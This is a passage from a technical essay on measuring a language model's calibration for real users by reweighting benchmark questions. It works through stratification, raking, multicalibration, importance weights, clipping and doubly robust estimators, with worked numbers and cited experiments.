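Even well-chosen strata can contain different questions on the benchmark and in use. If users' everyday questions are harder than the benchmark's, and at a confidence of 0.9 the model is right on 85% of them rather than 95%, the true ECE in the target is 5.0 points, but the estimate is still 1.4. A developer who has rerun the model on logged queries can at least compare its confidence on the two sets of questions within each stratum. If it gives a confidence of 0.9 to 80% of everyday questions on the benchmark but to only 60% in the logs, the two sets differ.

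Classifier mistakes cause a similar problem, even when the same classifier labels both sets. Suppose it labels a fifth of all obscure questions as everyday. Then 160 of the 360 benchmark questions labelled everyday are actually obscure, compared with 6 of every 76 in the target. Weighting by these labels gives an ECE of 4.4 points instead of 1.4. With hand-checked labels for the benchmark, the developer can measure the classifier's error rate and correct the target share. The classifier labels 24% of target queries as obscure, and it labels 80% of obscure queries correctly, so the true share is 0.24 / 0.8 = 30%. This correction works if the classifier's error rate is the same on the logs as on the benchmark.

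### Difficulty as a stratum

Confidence usually falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, so calibration is likely to vary strongly with difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark score as an average over the difficulties its questions happen to have.

They estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

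σ(ability(j) − difficulty(i))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A question that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and one that weak models also solve gets a low one. For most benchmarks they used 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters and ran each question up to 32 times per model.

Sun and colleagues found that ten of the 25 benchmarks they examined were far from an even spread of difficulty. They measured this as the average distance that questions would have to move along the difficulty scale, which runs from 0 to 1, to make the spread even. For MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the distance is 0.164. They also proved that if the score difference between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then moving to an even spread changes their average difference by at most L times this distance. The same argument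 applies to overconfidence. If a model's confidence minus accuracy changes by at most 0.5 per unit of difficulty, moving from the MATH-500 mix to an even one can change its average overconfidence by at most 0.5 × 0.164, or about 8 percentage points.

They default to an even spread when they have no information about the target. They prove that it is the only mix that never understates the average difference between two models, wherever on the scale that difference lies. For a calibration claim about use, logs usually provide some information about the target.

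Estimating the difficulty of a logged query is harder. Item response theory needs graded answers, which logs lack, so the developer has to predict difficulty from the text of the query or from how much several models disagree about it. The developer should then use the same predictor to sort the benchmark questions by difficulty. Difficulty must not be based on the tested model's own results, because if "hard" means "this model got it wrong", accuracy in the hard stratum is zero by construction.

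### Thin and empty strata

Every added feature multiplies the number of cells. Ten topics, three levels of difficulty and ten confidence bins make 300 cells, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions has, on average, about three answers per cell.

Even with only four cells, the worked example gives a noisy estimate. Accuracy on the 40 everyday answers at 0.5 confidence has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or 7.7 points, and those answers represent 14% of the target. Each bin's contribution to ECE has a standard error of about one point, as large as the contributions themselves. Because ECE takes absolute values, noise tends to raise it. If the true value is 1.4 points, estimates from new benchmarks of the same size would average about 2. Large weights make this worse by reducing the effective sample size.

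Merging strata reduces the noise, and it is harmless in two cases. If two strata have equal importance weights, the benchmark already contains them in the right proportions to each other. If the model has the same spread of confidence in both, and the same accuracy at each confidence level, their proportions do not matter. Merging everyday and obscure questions fits neither case and would bring back the unweighted 8.4 points. The developer should compare the weights and gaps of small strata before merging them.

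Reweighting cannot account for a stratum that the benchmark lacks. If 5% of target queries fall in such a stratum and ECE on the rest is 1.4 points, overall ECE could be as high as 0.95 × 1.4 + 5 = 6.3 points, since confidence and accuracy can differ by at most 100 points. The developer can report this upper bound or limit the calibration claim to the 95% of queries that the benchmark covers.

In 8 of the 25 benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found a gap, with no questions, covering at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, had a gap of 0.165. They used a language model to rewrite existing questions to a chosen difficulty. Adding three questions to a benchmark shortened its three largest gaps by 21% to 39% in total. The added questions help detect progress at a given difficulty, but three answers are far too few to estimate accuracy there at several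 levels of confidence.

### Raking when only the totals are known

Sometimes a researcher knows the target's topic shares and its language shares, but not the share of each topic-language combination. Outside researchers who rely on a company's published usage statistics are typically in this position. Raking adjusts the weights to match the topic shares, then the language shares, and repeats until both match.

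Suppose the target is 70% everyday questions and 60% English. The benchmark mix in the first column below has 50% everyday questions, so the topic step multiplies the everyday cells by 70 / 50 and the obscure cells by 30 / 50. English questions then make up 68% of the total, so the language step multiplies the English cells by 60 / 68 and the non-English cells by 40 / 32.

| Cell | Benchmark | After topic step | After language step | Final |
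|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, English | 40% | 56% | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| Everyday, other languages | 10% | 14% | 17.5% | 19.2% |
| Obscure, English | 20% | 12% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| Obscure, other languages | 30% | 18% | 22.5% | 20.8% |

Raking keeps the weights as close as possible to equal while matching the totals. *Efficient and Robust Transfer Learning of Optimal Individualized Treatment Regimes*, a paper in medical statistics, describes a more general method. The method chooses weights q(i) that add up to 1 and minimise the sum of q(i) × log q(i), subject to the weighted averages of chosen features matching their averages in the target. Each resulting weight is proportional to an exponential function of the features. The method is the same as raking when the features are category labels, but it can also match the averages of numeric features such as query length.

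The totals do not determine the share of questions in each cell. A target with 42%, 28%, 18% and 12% in the four cells has the same totals as the final column. Of the tables with these totals, raking produces the one that keeps the benchmark's association between topic and language, which may reflect only how its writers collected questions. Using a different table would not change average overconfidence if a change of language adds the same amount to overconfidence in every topic. For ECE, the same has to hold within each confidence bin. If the model is badly overconfident only on obscure questions in other languages, the result depends on that cell's share, which the published totals do not determine.

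### Do benchmark averages overstate reliability?

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues that users meet more errors than they would expect from an average over a model's strengths and weaknesses. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres between its pylons, where longer spans are less safe. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate at most 6 metres would be right to stay off the bridge, even though the simple average is below their limit.

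In the full model, tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the answers at randomly scattered points, averaging λ per unit of length, and interpolates between them. Its expected squared error, averaged over a gap of length X, is X / 6. A task placed at random is more likely to land in a long gap, in proportion to the gap's length, so the average gap around a task is 2/λ and the expected error on users' tasks is 1 / (3λ). This is twice the error found by weighting all gaps equally, which is 1 / (6λ) because the average gap has length 1/λ. Adding knowledge points lowers both errors but leaves their ratio at two.

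This is a stratification error, because the lower figure treats each gap as a stratum and counts it once, whatever its share of tasks. A benchmark that sampled tasks as often as users meet them would give 1 / (3λ), and Gans accepts that the size of the effect depends on how the evaluation samples tasks. The direction depends on his assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about subjects that training data cover densely, the benchmark could just as well overstate the error users see. OpenAI's models made far fewer errors on production-like prompts than on SimpleQA, although web browsing explains part of that difference. The argument is a good reason to match the benchmark's questions to those users ask, but not to lower every benchmark score.

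It also concerns error, which can double without any loss of calibration. If an AI in this model reported its expected error on every task, it would be calibrated in both long and short gaps, regardless of how often users' tasks fell in each.

### Calibration that holds under any mix

A model that is calibrated within every stratum is calibrated under any mix of those strata. Take a confidence level p, and let v(k) be the share of the answers at that level that come from stratum k in some mix. If accuracy at p is p in every stratum, then accuracy at p in the mix is

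sum over strata k of v(k) × p = p

because the shares add up to 1. Changing the mix changes only the shares. The converse also holds, since a target can consist of a single stratum, and a model that is calibrated under every mix must therefore be calibrated in each.

Even without target shares, the strata's own ECEs set an upper limit on the pooled ECE. When the bins are the same, the pooled ECE can't exceed the average of the strata's ECEs, so it can't exceed the largest of them either. In the worked example, no mix of everyday and obscure questions can give an ECE above 12 points. This limit holds only if the questions within each stratum stay the same.

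A developer can aim for this property by correcting confidence separately in each stratum. In the example, 0.9 becomes 0.95 for everyday questions and 0.75 for obscure ones, while 0.5 becomes 0.6 for everyday questions and 0.4 for obscure ones. ECE is then zero at any mix of the two. The correction also improves the ranking of answers, raising AUROC in the target from 0.77 to 0.82. No single increasing function applied to all confidences can improve the ranking. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* reports that corrections by subgroup also raised AUROC in several models that predict whether changes to a protein cause disease.

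### Multicalibration

Real categories overlap. A question can be medical, in Spanish and very long, and correcting for one of these features can upset the calibration of another. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018 as a fairness condition, requires calibration in all of a large collection of overlapping groups at once. Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, give the definition in this form. A predictor f is multicalibrated for a collection of functions C, with tolerance α, if for every function c in C

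|average of c(f(x), x) × (f(x) − y)| ≤ α

Here x is a question with its features, f(x) is the model's confidence in its answer, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If c is 1 for Spanish questions answered with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and 0 for all others, the condition limits the gap between confidence and accuracy on those Spanish questions.

The standard algorithm looks for a function for which the condition fails, shifts confidence slightly in the direction that reduces the violation, and repeats until it finds none. It has to stop because every shift improves the fit. When c only marks membership in a group, a shift of size α lowers the Brier score by at least α², and the Brier score starts no higher than 1, so the algorithm makes at most 1/α² shifts.

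The tolerance α allows large gaps in small groups because the average is taken over all questions. If a cell holds 2% of the answers and α is 0.01, the gap in that cell can be as large as 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. That gap would show up in the average for a target that consists mostly of such questions.

Finer groups also require more data. In simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), more groups and narrower bins improved calibration but could slightly increase prediction error, particularly when they split the data into many small cells. Stopping the algorithm early limited this increase. For language models, Ye and Li cite Detommaso and colleagues (2024), who formed groups from clusters of similar texts or from a language model's annotations and used them to score likely hallucinations.

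### Universal adaptability

Multicalibration can also replace separate weighting for each new target. In *Universal adaptability* (2022), Kim, Kern and colleagues call a predictor universally adaptable if the average of its predictions over any target estimates the average outcome there nearly as well as weights made for that target. The developer fits the predictor once on labelled source data, and then needs only unlabelled queries from each target.

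The reason is short. Let w(x) be the importance weight of question x. Under covariate shift, accuracy in the target is the benchmark average of w(x) × y, and mean confidence in the target is the benchmark average of w(x) × f(x). The difference between them is the benchmark average of

w(x) × (f(x) − y)

If w is one of the functions in C, multicalibration keeps this difference within α, even if the developer does not know which function is w. If no function in C matches the true weights, the theorem of Kim and colleagues adds a term to the bound for the distance between the true weights and their best approximation in C.

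The result assumes covariate shift, overlap and a collection C that contains a function close to the true weights. The main theorem uses a weaker condition, often called multiaccuracy, in which each function c in C depends on the question but not on the model's confidence. This is enough to estimate overall accuracy on the target questions, but the model could still be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.5 by amounts that cancel.

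For the calibration curve, the condition must hold at each level of confidence. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines multicalibration this way and explains that a multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated in the target if the collection includes the target's importance weights. Ye and Li prove an approximate version, in which the error in the target grows with the distance between the true weights and the nearest weights in the collection.

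Kim and colleagues tested their method on two American health surveys, using 20,050 adults from one to estimate 15-year mortality in the other. Mortality was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target, so the unadjusted estimate was 10.1 points too high. Weighting the source to match the target reduced the error to 2.4 points. They also averaged the predictions of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, over the target. The error was 1.1 points, or 0.5 after multicalibration. The ranking differed in some subgroups. For people aged 18 to 24, whose actual mortality was 2.2%, the multicalibrated forest was off by 1.8 points and the weights by almost nothing.

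In a second experiment, the multicalibrated predictor's error depended on how well C fit the shift. The researchers used 31,319 online interviews to estimate voter turnout in artificial targets that differed more and more from the source. When they searched for violations with decision trees, the predictor had low error if the shift followed a decision tree, but considerable error if it followed a logistic curve. Searching with ridge regression, a form of linear regression, kept the overall error low. For a language model, a collection built from topics alone does not protect against a shift towards harder questions within each topic.

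The guarantee fails under conditional shift, because the importance weights then depend on the outcome as well as the question. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to functions of both, but a predictor that satisfies the extended condition may not exist. For example, if the functions include the outcome y itself, the predictor would have to predict with certainty whether each answer is correct. Under covariate shift, the ordinary condition can always be satisfied, because the true probability of a correct answer satisfies it for every group.

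## Weighting individual questions by their frequency in the target

Category weights treat all questions in a stratum alike. If users' everyday questions are harder than the benchmark's, a developer who weights only by topic misses the difference. The developer can instead give each benchmark question its own importance weight, based on its text and other features. This removes the need to choose strata in advance, but it requires a statistical model to estimate the weights. A few questions can also end up with most of the total weight.

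### The importance-weighting identity

Let p(x) be the share of benchmark questions with features x, and q(x) the share of target queries with those features. The importance weight is w(x) = q(x) / p(x). Let L be any number computed from a single answer, such as its squared error, and let m(x) be the average of L over answers to questions with features x. If covariate shift holds and the model runs in the same setup, m(x) is the same in both populations. Then

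average of L in the target = sum over x of q(x) × m(x)

= sum over x of p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × m(x)

= benchmark average of w(x) × L

The first line relies on covariate shift, because it combines the target's mix of questions with values of m(x) that can be estimated only from the benchmark. The second line multiplies and divides by p(x), so it requires overlap, meaning that p(x) is nonzero for every question that occurs in the target. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation for continuous features, with integrals in place of sums.

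Setting L to 1 for every answer shows that the weights average 1 over the benchmark, which is a useful check on estimated weights. The category weights in the earlier example also average 1, since 200 everyday questions at 3.5 and 800 obscure ones at 0.375 add up to 1,000, the number of questions.

### Why ECE needs an extra step

The identity applies directly to the Brier score because that score is an average of one squared error per answer. The developer multiplies each squared error by its question's weight and takes the mean.

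ECE takes the absolute value only after averaging within a bin, so it is not an average of per-question scores. A calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of zero, but its average |confidence − correctness| over single answers is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The identity does apply to the two averages inside each bin. With W(b) for the total weight of the answers in bin b and W for the total over all bins,

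acc(b) = (1 / W(b)) × sum over answers i in b of w(i) × y(i)

conf(b) = (1 / W(b)) × sum over answers i in b of w(i) × p(i)

ECE in the target = sum over bins b of (W(b) / W) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where p(i) and y(i) have the same meaning as in the Brier score. A tempting shortcut is to take each bin's share from the target but keep the benchmark's unweighted accuracy. In the example of everyday and obscure questions, this gives 0.68 × 8.3 + 0.32 × 8.5 = 8.4 percentage points, the same as no correction at all. The weighted accuracies give the right answer, 1.4 points.

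*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses weighted averages inside each bin, with bin edges chosen so that every bin has the same total weight. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) computes the same averages for a language model's probability estimates, but its bins hold equal numbers of items. With very uneven weights, equal counts can leave one bin with most of the weight and others with almost none. (The weights in the language-model paper depend only on the outcome, so they correct for a changed base rate and not for covariate shift. Those in the X-ray paper depend on the outcome and on other information.)

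### From logged queries to weights

The developer first turns each benchmark question and each logged query into a list of features. A common choice is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The developer can also add topic, length, language and predicted difficulty.

Williams and colleagues found that exam-style wording makes benchmark questions easy to recognize, so a classifier given the raw text may separate them from target questions almost perfectly. Nearly every benchmark question would then get a weight close to zero. Leaving wording out of the classifier's features restores overlap between the two sets, but this is safe only if the language model is equally accurate on both styles of question. If it isn't, the change in style becomes conditional shift, which the weights can't correct.

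*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimated how often a set of candidate labels from an image classifier would leave out the right one. Weights based on the classifiers' own scores gave closer estimates than weights based on embeddings in all 12 comparisons. For calibration, however, the weights can't be based on confidence alone, because answers with the same confidence would all get the same weight and accuracy at that confidence would stay as it was on the benchmark.

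Next, the developer trains a classifier to tell benchmark questions from logged queries. Let g(x) be its probability that an item with features x comes from the benchmark, and let n(B) and n(T) be the numbers of benchmark questions and logged queries in its training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item comes from the benchmark are

g(x) / (1 − g(x)) = [n(B) × p(x)] / [n(T) × q(x)]

and rearranging gives the weight:

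w(x) = q(x) / p(x) = [n(B) / n(T)] × (1 − g(x)) / g(x)

The first factor corrects for the different sizes of the two samples. With 1,000 benchmark questions and 10,000 logged queries, it is 0.1. A question with g(x) = 0.04 has (1 − g) / g = 24, so its weight is 0.1 × 24 = 2.4. Without the first factor, a developer would conclude that such questions are 24 times as frequent in the target as in the benchmark, instead of 2.4 times.

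Small errors in the classifier's probability can greatly change the weight. With equal sample sizes, a question with a true weight of 12 should get a probability of 1/13, or 0.077. A probability of 0.05 would make its weight 19, and 0.10 would make it 9. The classifier therefore has to be well calibrated, at least near zero. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, recalibrate it before they compute weights. Overfitting is another danger, because a classifier that has memorized the benchmark questions will assign them probabilities that are too high, which makes their weights too small. The usual precaution is to split the data into parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others.

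Another way to estimate the ratio q(x) / p(x) is to match the averages of features, as in the general form of raking. Kimura and Hino warn that estimates of the ratio become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. One remedy they describe is to build a chain of intermediate data sets between the two, estimate the ratio for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results.

The developer then normalizes the weights by dividing them by their mean, so that they average 1. Without this step, weights that average 1.1 would give an estimated accuracy of 110% when every answer is correct. Normalizing also cancels any constant factor in the weights, so an error in the ratio of sample sizes no longer affects the result.

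The developer can then clip the weights, replacing any above a chosen limit with that limit, and use the clipped weights in the Brier or ECE formula.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. If answers are independent and their outcomes all have the same variance v, the weighted mean has variance

v × (sum of w(i)²) / (sum of w(i))²

An unweighted mean of n answers has variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

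effective sample size = (sum of w(i))² / (sum of w(i)²)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 benchmark questions represent 60% of the target queries. Each of the 50 gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, and each of the other 950 gets 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 50 × 144 + 950 × 0.177 = 7,368. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 7,368, or about 136. With accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 equally weighted questions.

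The 50 heavily weighted questions account for 98% of the sum of squared weights, so almost all the uncertainty comes from them. Adding 1,000 more questions of the common kind would raise the effective sample size only from 136 to 137, while adding 50 of the rare kind would raise it to 265. A developer who is able to write new benchmark questions can use the weights to decide which kind to add.

### What clipping costs and what it saves

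Clipping gives too little weight to the questions the benchmark has too few of, which pulls the estimate back towards the unweighted figure, but it increases the effective sample size. The table shows this for the same 1,000 questions. It also shows another way to reduce large weights, raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a power of 0 makes them all equal.

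| Weights | Share of total weight on the 50 questions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 60% | 136 |
| Clipped at 5 | 38% | 298 |
| Square roots of the full weights | 22% | 624 |
| All equal | 5% | 1,000 |

Suppose the Brier score is 0.25 on the 50 questions and 0.10 on the others. The true target score is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.19. With weights clipped at 5, the estimate averages 0.158, which is 0.032 too low. If squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group, clipping reduces the standard error from 0.021 to 0.014, but the bias outweighs this reduction and the clipped estimate is worse overall. Clipping at 5 would improve the estimate only if the two groups' Brier scores differed by less than about 0.07.

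A developer doesn't know the true score but can repeat the estimate with several limits on the weights. If the estimate keeps moving in one direction as the limit rises, clipping is probably hiding a real difference between common and rare questions. In *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, a looser limit allowed large weights on a tiny share of the images (at most 0.27% in one setting). The estimates then rose on average and varied more from one sample to the next.

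Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a regression model at each of several powers and average the fits, with averaging weights chosen from the data, so they don't have to choose a single power. Their method is for making predictions in the target, but evaluation involves the same trade-off, and the best power can lie between the two extremes.

### Noise makes a calibrated model look miscalibrated

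Random errors in different bins add up in ECE instead of cancelling, so even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite sample.

With the full weights on the 1,000 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of roughly 9 percentage points by chance, compared with 3.2 points if the questions were weighted equally. This assumes that all answers have confidence and accuracy close to 80%, and that the questions are divided into ten bins of equal total weight, each with the same mix of heavy and light questions. With the full weights, each bin has an effective sample size of 13.6, so the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 13.6), or 10.9 points. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard error. The expected gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin is therefore 0.80 × 10.9 = 8.7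 points, and so is the expected ECE.

Real miscalibration is hard to see because even a model with no calibration error would have an expected ECE of about 9 points. If the model were overconfident by 10 points in every bin, its expected ECE would be only about 12 points.

A developer can find out how much of an ECE is noise by simulating a calibrated model. Each answer keeps its confidence and weight but is randomly marked correct with probability equal to its confidence. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs a calibrated model would produce with those weights and bins. Only an ECE above that range is evidence of miscalibration.

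Using fewer bins also reduces the noise. With two bins instead of ten, the chance ECE in the example falls to 3.9 points, but errors can cancel out within a wide bin and go undetected. Afrin and Shihab avoid much of the problem by using two proper scoring rules, the Brier score and log loss, as their main measures and ECE only as a secondary one. This also prevents a model from scoring well when its confidence is calibrated but uninformative.

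### Combining weights with a model of the errors

Weighting relies entirely on the classifier that separates benchmark from target. Another approach is to predict the loss. The developer fits a model h(x) of the average loss on benchmark questions with features x, and then averages its predictions over the logged queries. This fails if h is wrong. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, combine the two approaches in one estimator:

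estimate = (1 / n(T)) × [sum over target queries j of h(x(j)) + sum over benchmark questions i of ((1 − g(x(i))) / g(x(i))) × (L(i) − h(x(i)))]

Here L(i) is the actual loss on benchmark question i. The first sum gives the predicted loss in the target. The second corrects it by adding the prediction errors on the benchmark, weighted to match the target. The sampling-ratio factor is already included because the second sum is divided by n(T) rather than n(B).

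Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust, because with enough data it gives the right answer if either of the two models is right. If h is right, its errors L − h average zero for every kind of question. The second sum then averages zero whatever the weights are, and the first sum is correct by itself. If g is right, the weights turn the benchmark average of h into its target average, so h drops out of the two sums and only the weighted loss remains. Under covariate shift and overlap, the error in large samples is

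benchmark average of (estimated weight − true weight) × (true average loss − h)

which is zero whenever either factor is zero for every question. It also tends to be small when both models are only slightly wrong, because it multiplies their errors.

In the example with clipped weights, weighting alone gave a Brier score of 0.158, while the true value was 0.19. Suppose h predicts a loss of 0.22 for the rare questions, where the true average is 0.25, and correctly predicts 0.10 for the others. Averaging h over the target gives 0.172. The error of 0.03 on the rare questions, multiplied by their 38% share of the clipped weight, adds 0.012. The combined estimate is 0.184, which is closer to the true value than either method alone.

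For the Brier score, h only has to predict c(x), the chance that an answer will be correct, because the expected squared error is p² + c(x) × (1 − 2p), where p is the model's confidence. The developer already knows p for the logged queries from the rerun. To estimate ECE, the developer can apply the same estimator to each bin, with L equal to confidence minus correctness for answers in the bin and 0 for all others, then add up the absolute values. This estimate has the same upward bias from noise as before.

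Morrison and colleagues tested the estimator in 1,000 simulations, each with a total of 1,000 observations from the source and target. The unweighted source estimate of the Brier score was 12% too low. They then made each model wrong in turn by leaving out necessary squared terms. Weighting was biased when g was wrong, and predicting the loss was biased when h was wrong, but the combined estimator was biased only when both were wrong. When they fitted both models with flexible curves, without specifying the correct form, the combined estimator's bias was 1.1%.

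The researchers also evaluated a lung cancer prediction model. The source was 25,825 participants in a screening trial, and the target was the American adults who would have qualified for the trial, represented by 189 people from a national health survey. Weighting gave a Brier score of 0.052 (standard error 0.0075), the combined estimator gave 0.049 (0.0067), and predicting the loss gave 0.049 (0.0049). All three were well above the unweighted estimate. The survey did not record who later developed cancer, so this comparison can't show which estimate was closest to the true score. In a separate test, they split the trial data into an artificial source and target with known outcomes, and all three methods came close to the true score.

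The standard errors came from bootstrapping, which means repeating the whole estimate on random resamples of the data. For a language model, each repetition has to resample both the logged queries and the benchmark, then retrain the classifier. Otherwise the standard error leaves out uncertainty in the weights.

### The 2020 experiments on images

Much of the direct evidence on importance weights and calibration comes from image classifiers. Two papers from 2020 used weights to fit a correction to a classifier's confidence, then tested the weights indirectly by measuring the corrected classifier's ECE on labelled target images.

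Park and colleagues trained networks on one set of images (the source) and applied them to another (the target). They corrected confidence with temperature scaling, which rescales a network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. They chose that number using unweighted source data, weighted source data, or weighted source data with new features trained to make source and target images hard to tell apart. MNIST and USPS are sets of handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. The figures are ECE in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

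| Trained on → applied to | No correction | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted, new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |

Weighting alone helped greatly in the first row and slightly in the second, but made results worse in the other two. In the last row, most source images had weights near zero because handwritten digits don't look much like house numbers in photographs. The result depended on a few images, whose weights varied greatly between runs on the same data. The new features did better there, but they are also part of the corrected classifier, so they change its confidences. A developer who wants to measure the calibration of an existing language model can use new features only to compute the weights.

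Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, first tested the method with known weights. They mixed two kinds of CIFAR-10 images in different proportions in the source and the target. In one test, the ratio was 1 to 4 in the source and 4 to 1 in the target, so the correct weights were 4 and 1/4. ECE was 0.163 after an unweighted correction, 0.040 after a weighted one, and 0.037 after one fitted with target labels. Weighting made little difference when the two mixes were similar. The test shows that the correction works when the weights are right, but the kind of image was also what the classifier had to predict, so the shift was closer to label shift than to a change in the mix of questions.

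Pampari and Ermon then estimated the weights with a classifier, as a developer would have to, and tested them on 12 pairs from Office-Home, a collection of drawings and photographs of everyday objects. With Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the network's outputs, weighting lowered ECE in 11 pairs and left it unchanged in one. With temperature scaling, it lowered ECE in six pairs and raised it in six. In another experiment, adding enough noise to known weights made the weighted correction worse than no correction. They normalized their weights but did not try clipping, which might have helped in the worst cases.

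Newer methods continue this line of work. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), for example, reports calibration curves closer to the diagonal on simulated covariate shift.

### Predicting one code benchmark from another

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, used importance weights to predict the average scores of four CodeLlama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on one set of programming tasks from the models' results on another. One set was BigCodeBench, with 1,140 tasks, and the other combined HumanEval with seven variants of it, for 992 tasks. To weight each prompt, they converted it to an embedding, used neural networks called importance weighted autoencoders to estimate how common it would be in each set, and divided one estimate by the other. They clipped the weights at the 90th percentile.

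For CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution, the predictions were off by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, and by 1.1 on average. For pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt, they were off by about 2 points. The researchers tested pass@1 only on the smallest model because their computing budget was limited.

These errors are small, possibly because the task was easy. Several of the simpler methods had an average error of 1.7 points. For each model, their errors in the two directions were equal in size and opposite in sign, as they would be if a method just returned the source's average score. This suggests that the two sets have nearly the same average CodeBLEU scores, and that weighting reduced the error only from about 1.7 points to 1.1.

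The results also depended heavily on technical choices. The average error was about 30 points when Gaussian mixtures, a more traditional statistical model, replaced the autoencoders. Other clipping limits gave errors of up to 5.3 points, and with only 100 prompts in each set, the largest error was 17.3 points. Shi and colleagues chose the 90th percentile as their limit after comparing limits on tasks whose true scores they knew. A developer with unlabelled traffic can't do that, so I expect larger errors in practice. Estimating average scores is also less demanding than estimating calibration, which requires the right accuracy at each level of confidence. Weighting can fail outright across natural language tasks, which differ from one another more than two sets of programming prompts do.

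### Newer uses

*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) uses weights when only an unrepresentative part of the recordings from a system in use has been labelled. Overlap is easier to achieve in this case because the labelled recordings come from the target itself. It holds as long as every kind of recording had some chance of being labelled.

*CORA* (2026) concerns AI agents that operate a phone, and it decides which of their actions are too risky to carry out unchecked. It weights each past case by how much more often the app on screen appears in the target than in the calibration data, and clips the ratio at both ends. With L between 0 and 1, it then chooses the largest risk threshold for which

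(sum of w(i) × L(i) + w(max)) / (sum of w(i) + w(max)) ≤ α

where α is the tolerated risk and w(max) is the upper clipping limit. The extra w(max) acts as one more case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. It makes the threshold more cautious, especially when there are few cases or the limit is high. The paper presents the weighting as a conservative extension and does not claim that it preserves the method's exact guarantee.

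Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, deal with benchmarks for which reliable grades are expensive. They assume that a random subset of questions has been graded, while a cheap signal, such as a score from another language model, is available for all of them. With one signal, their estimate of the average score in use is

weighted accuracy on graded questions − β × (weighted signal on graded questions − weighted signal on all questions)

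where β measures how strongly the signal predicts correctness. Suppose weighted accuracy on the graded questions is 82%, the weighted signal averages 0.75 on them and 0.72 on the whole benchmark, and β is 0.8. The graded questions were slightly easier than the rest, and the estimate drops to 82 − 0.8 × 3 = 79.6%. The signal does not need to be calibrated, because only the difference between its two averages matters.

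This adjustment reduces the noise from having few grades. Unlike the doubly robust estimator, it can't compensate for wrong weights, because both averages of the signal use the same weights and neither includes the logged queries. The researchers derived the version for deployment but tested only their main method, which estimates accuracy separately for each subject or difficulty level of a benchmark.

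## What happens to calibration when the share of answerable questions changes

Question weights can only correct for features that a developer can see in a logged query, and answerability is often not one of them. A question about a minor composer looks the same whether or not the composer existed. If unanswerable questions make up a larger share of users' questions than of the benchmark, a larger share of the model's answers will be wrong at every confidence level it uses for such questions. One correction needs only the model's overall accuracy on the benchmark and on users' questions, but it relies on the label-shift assumption.

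### Two kinds of unanswerable question

Nobody can answer a question that rests on a false premise, concerns an invented person, or asks for something no one has found out. A useful test for questions with no documented answer, from *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), is whether they would stay unanswerable even with more context.

Other questions have a correct answer that a particular system cannot give, because they concern events after its training data ends or a document it has never seen. More context helps with these questions, so the share of answerable questions depends on the product's tools as well as its users.

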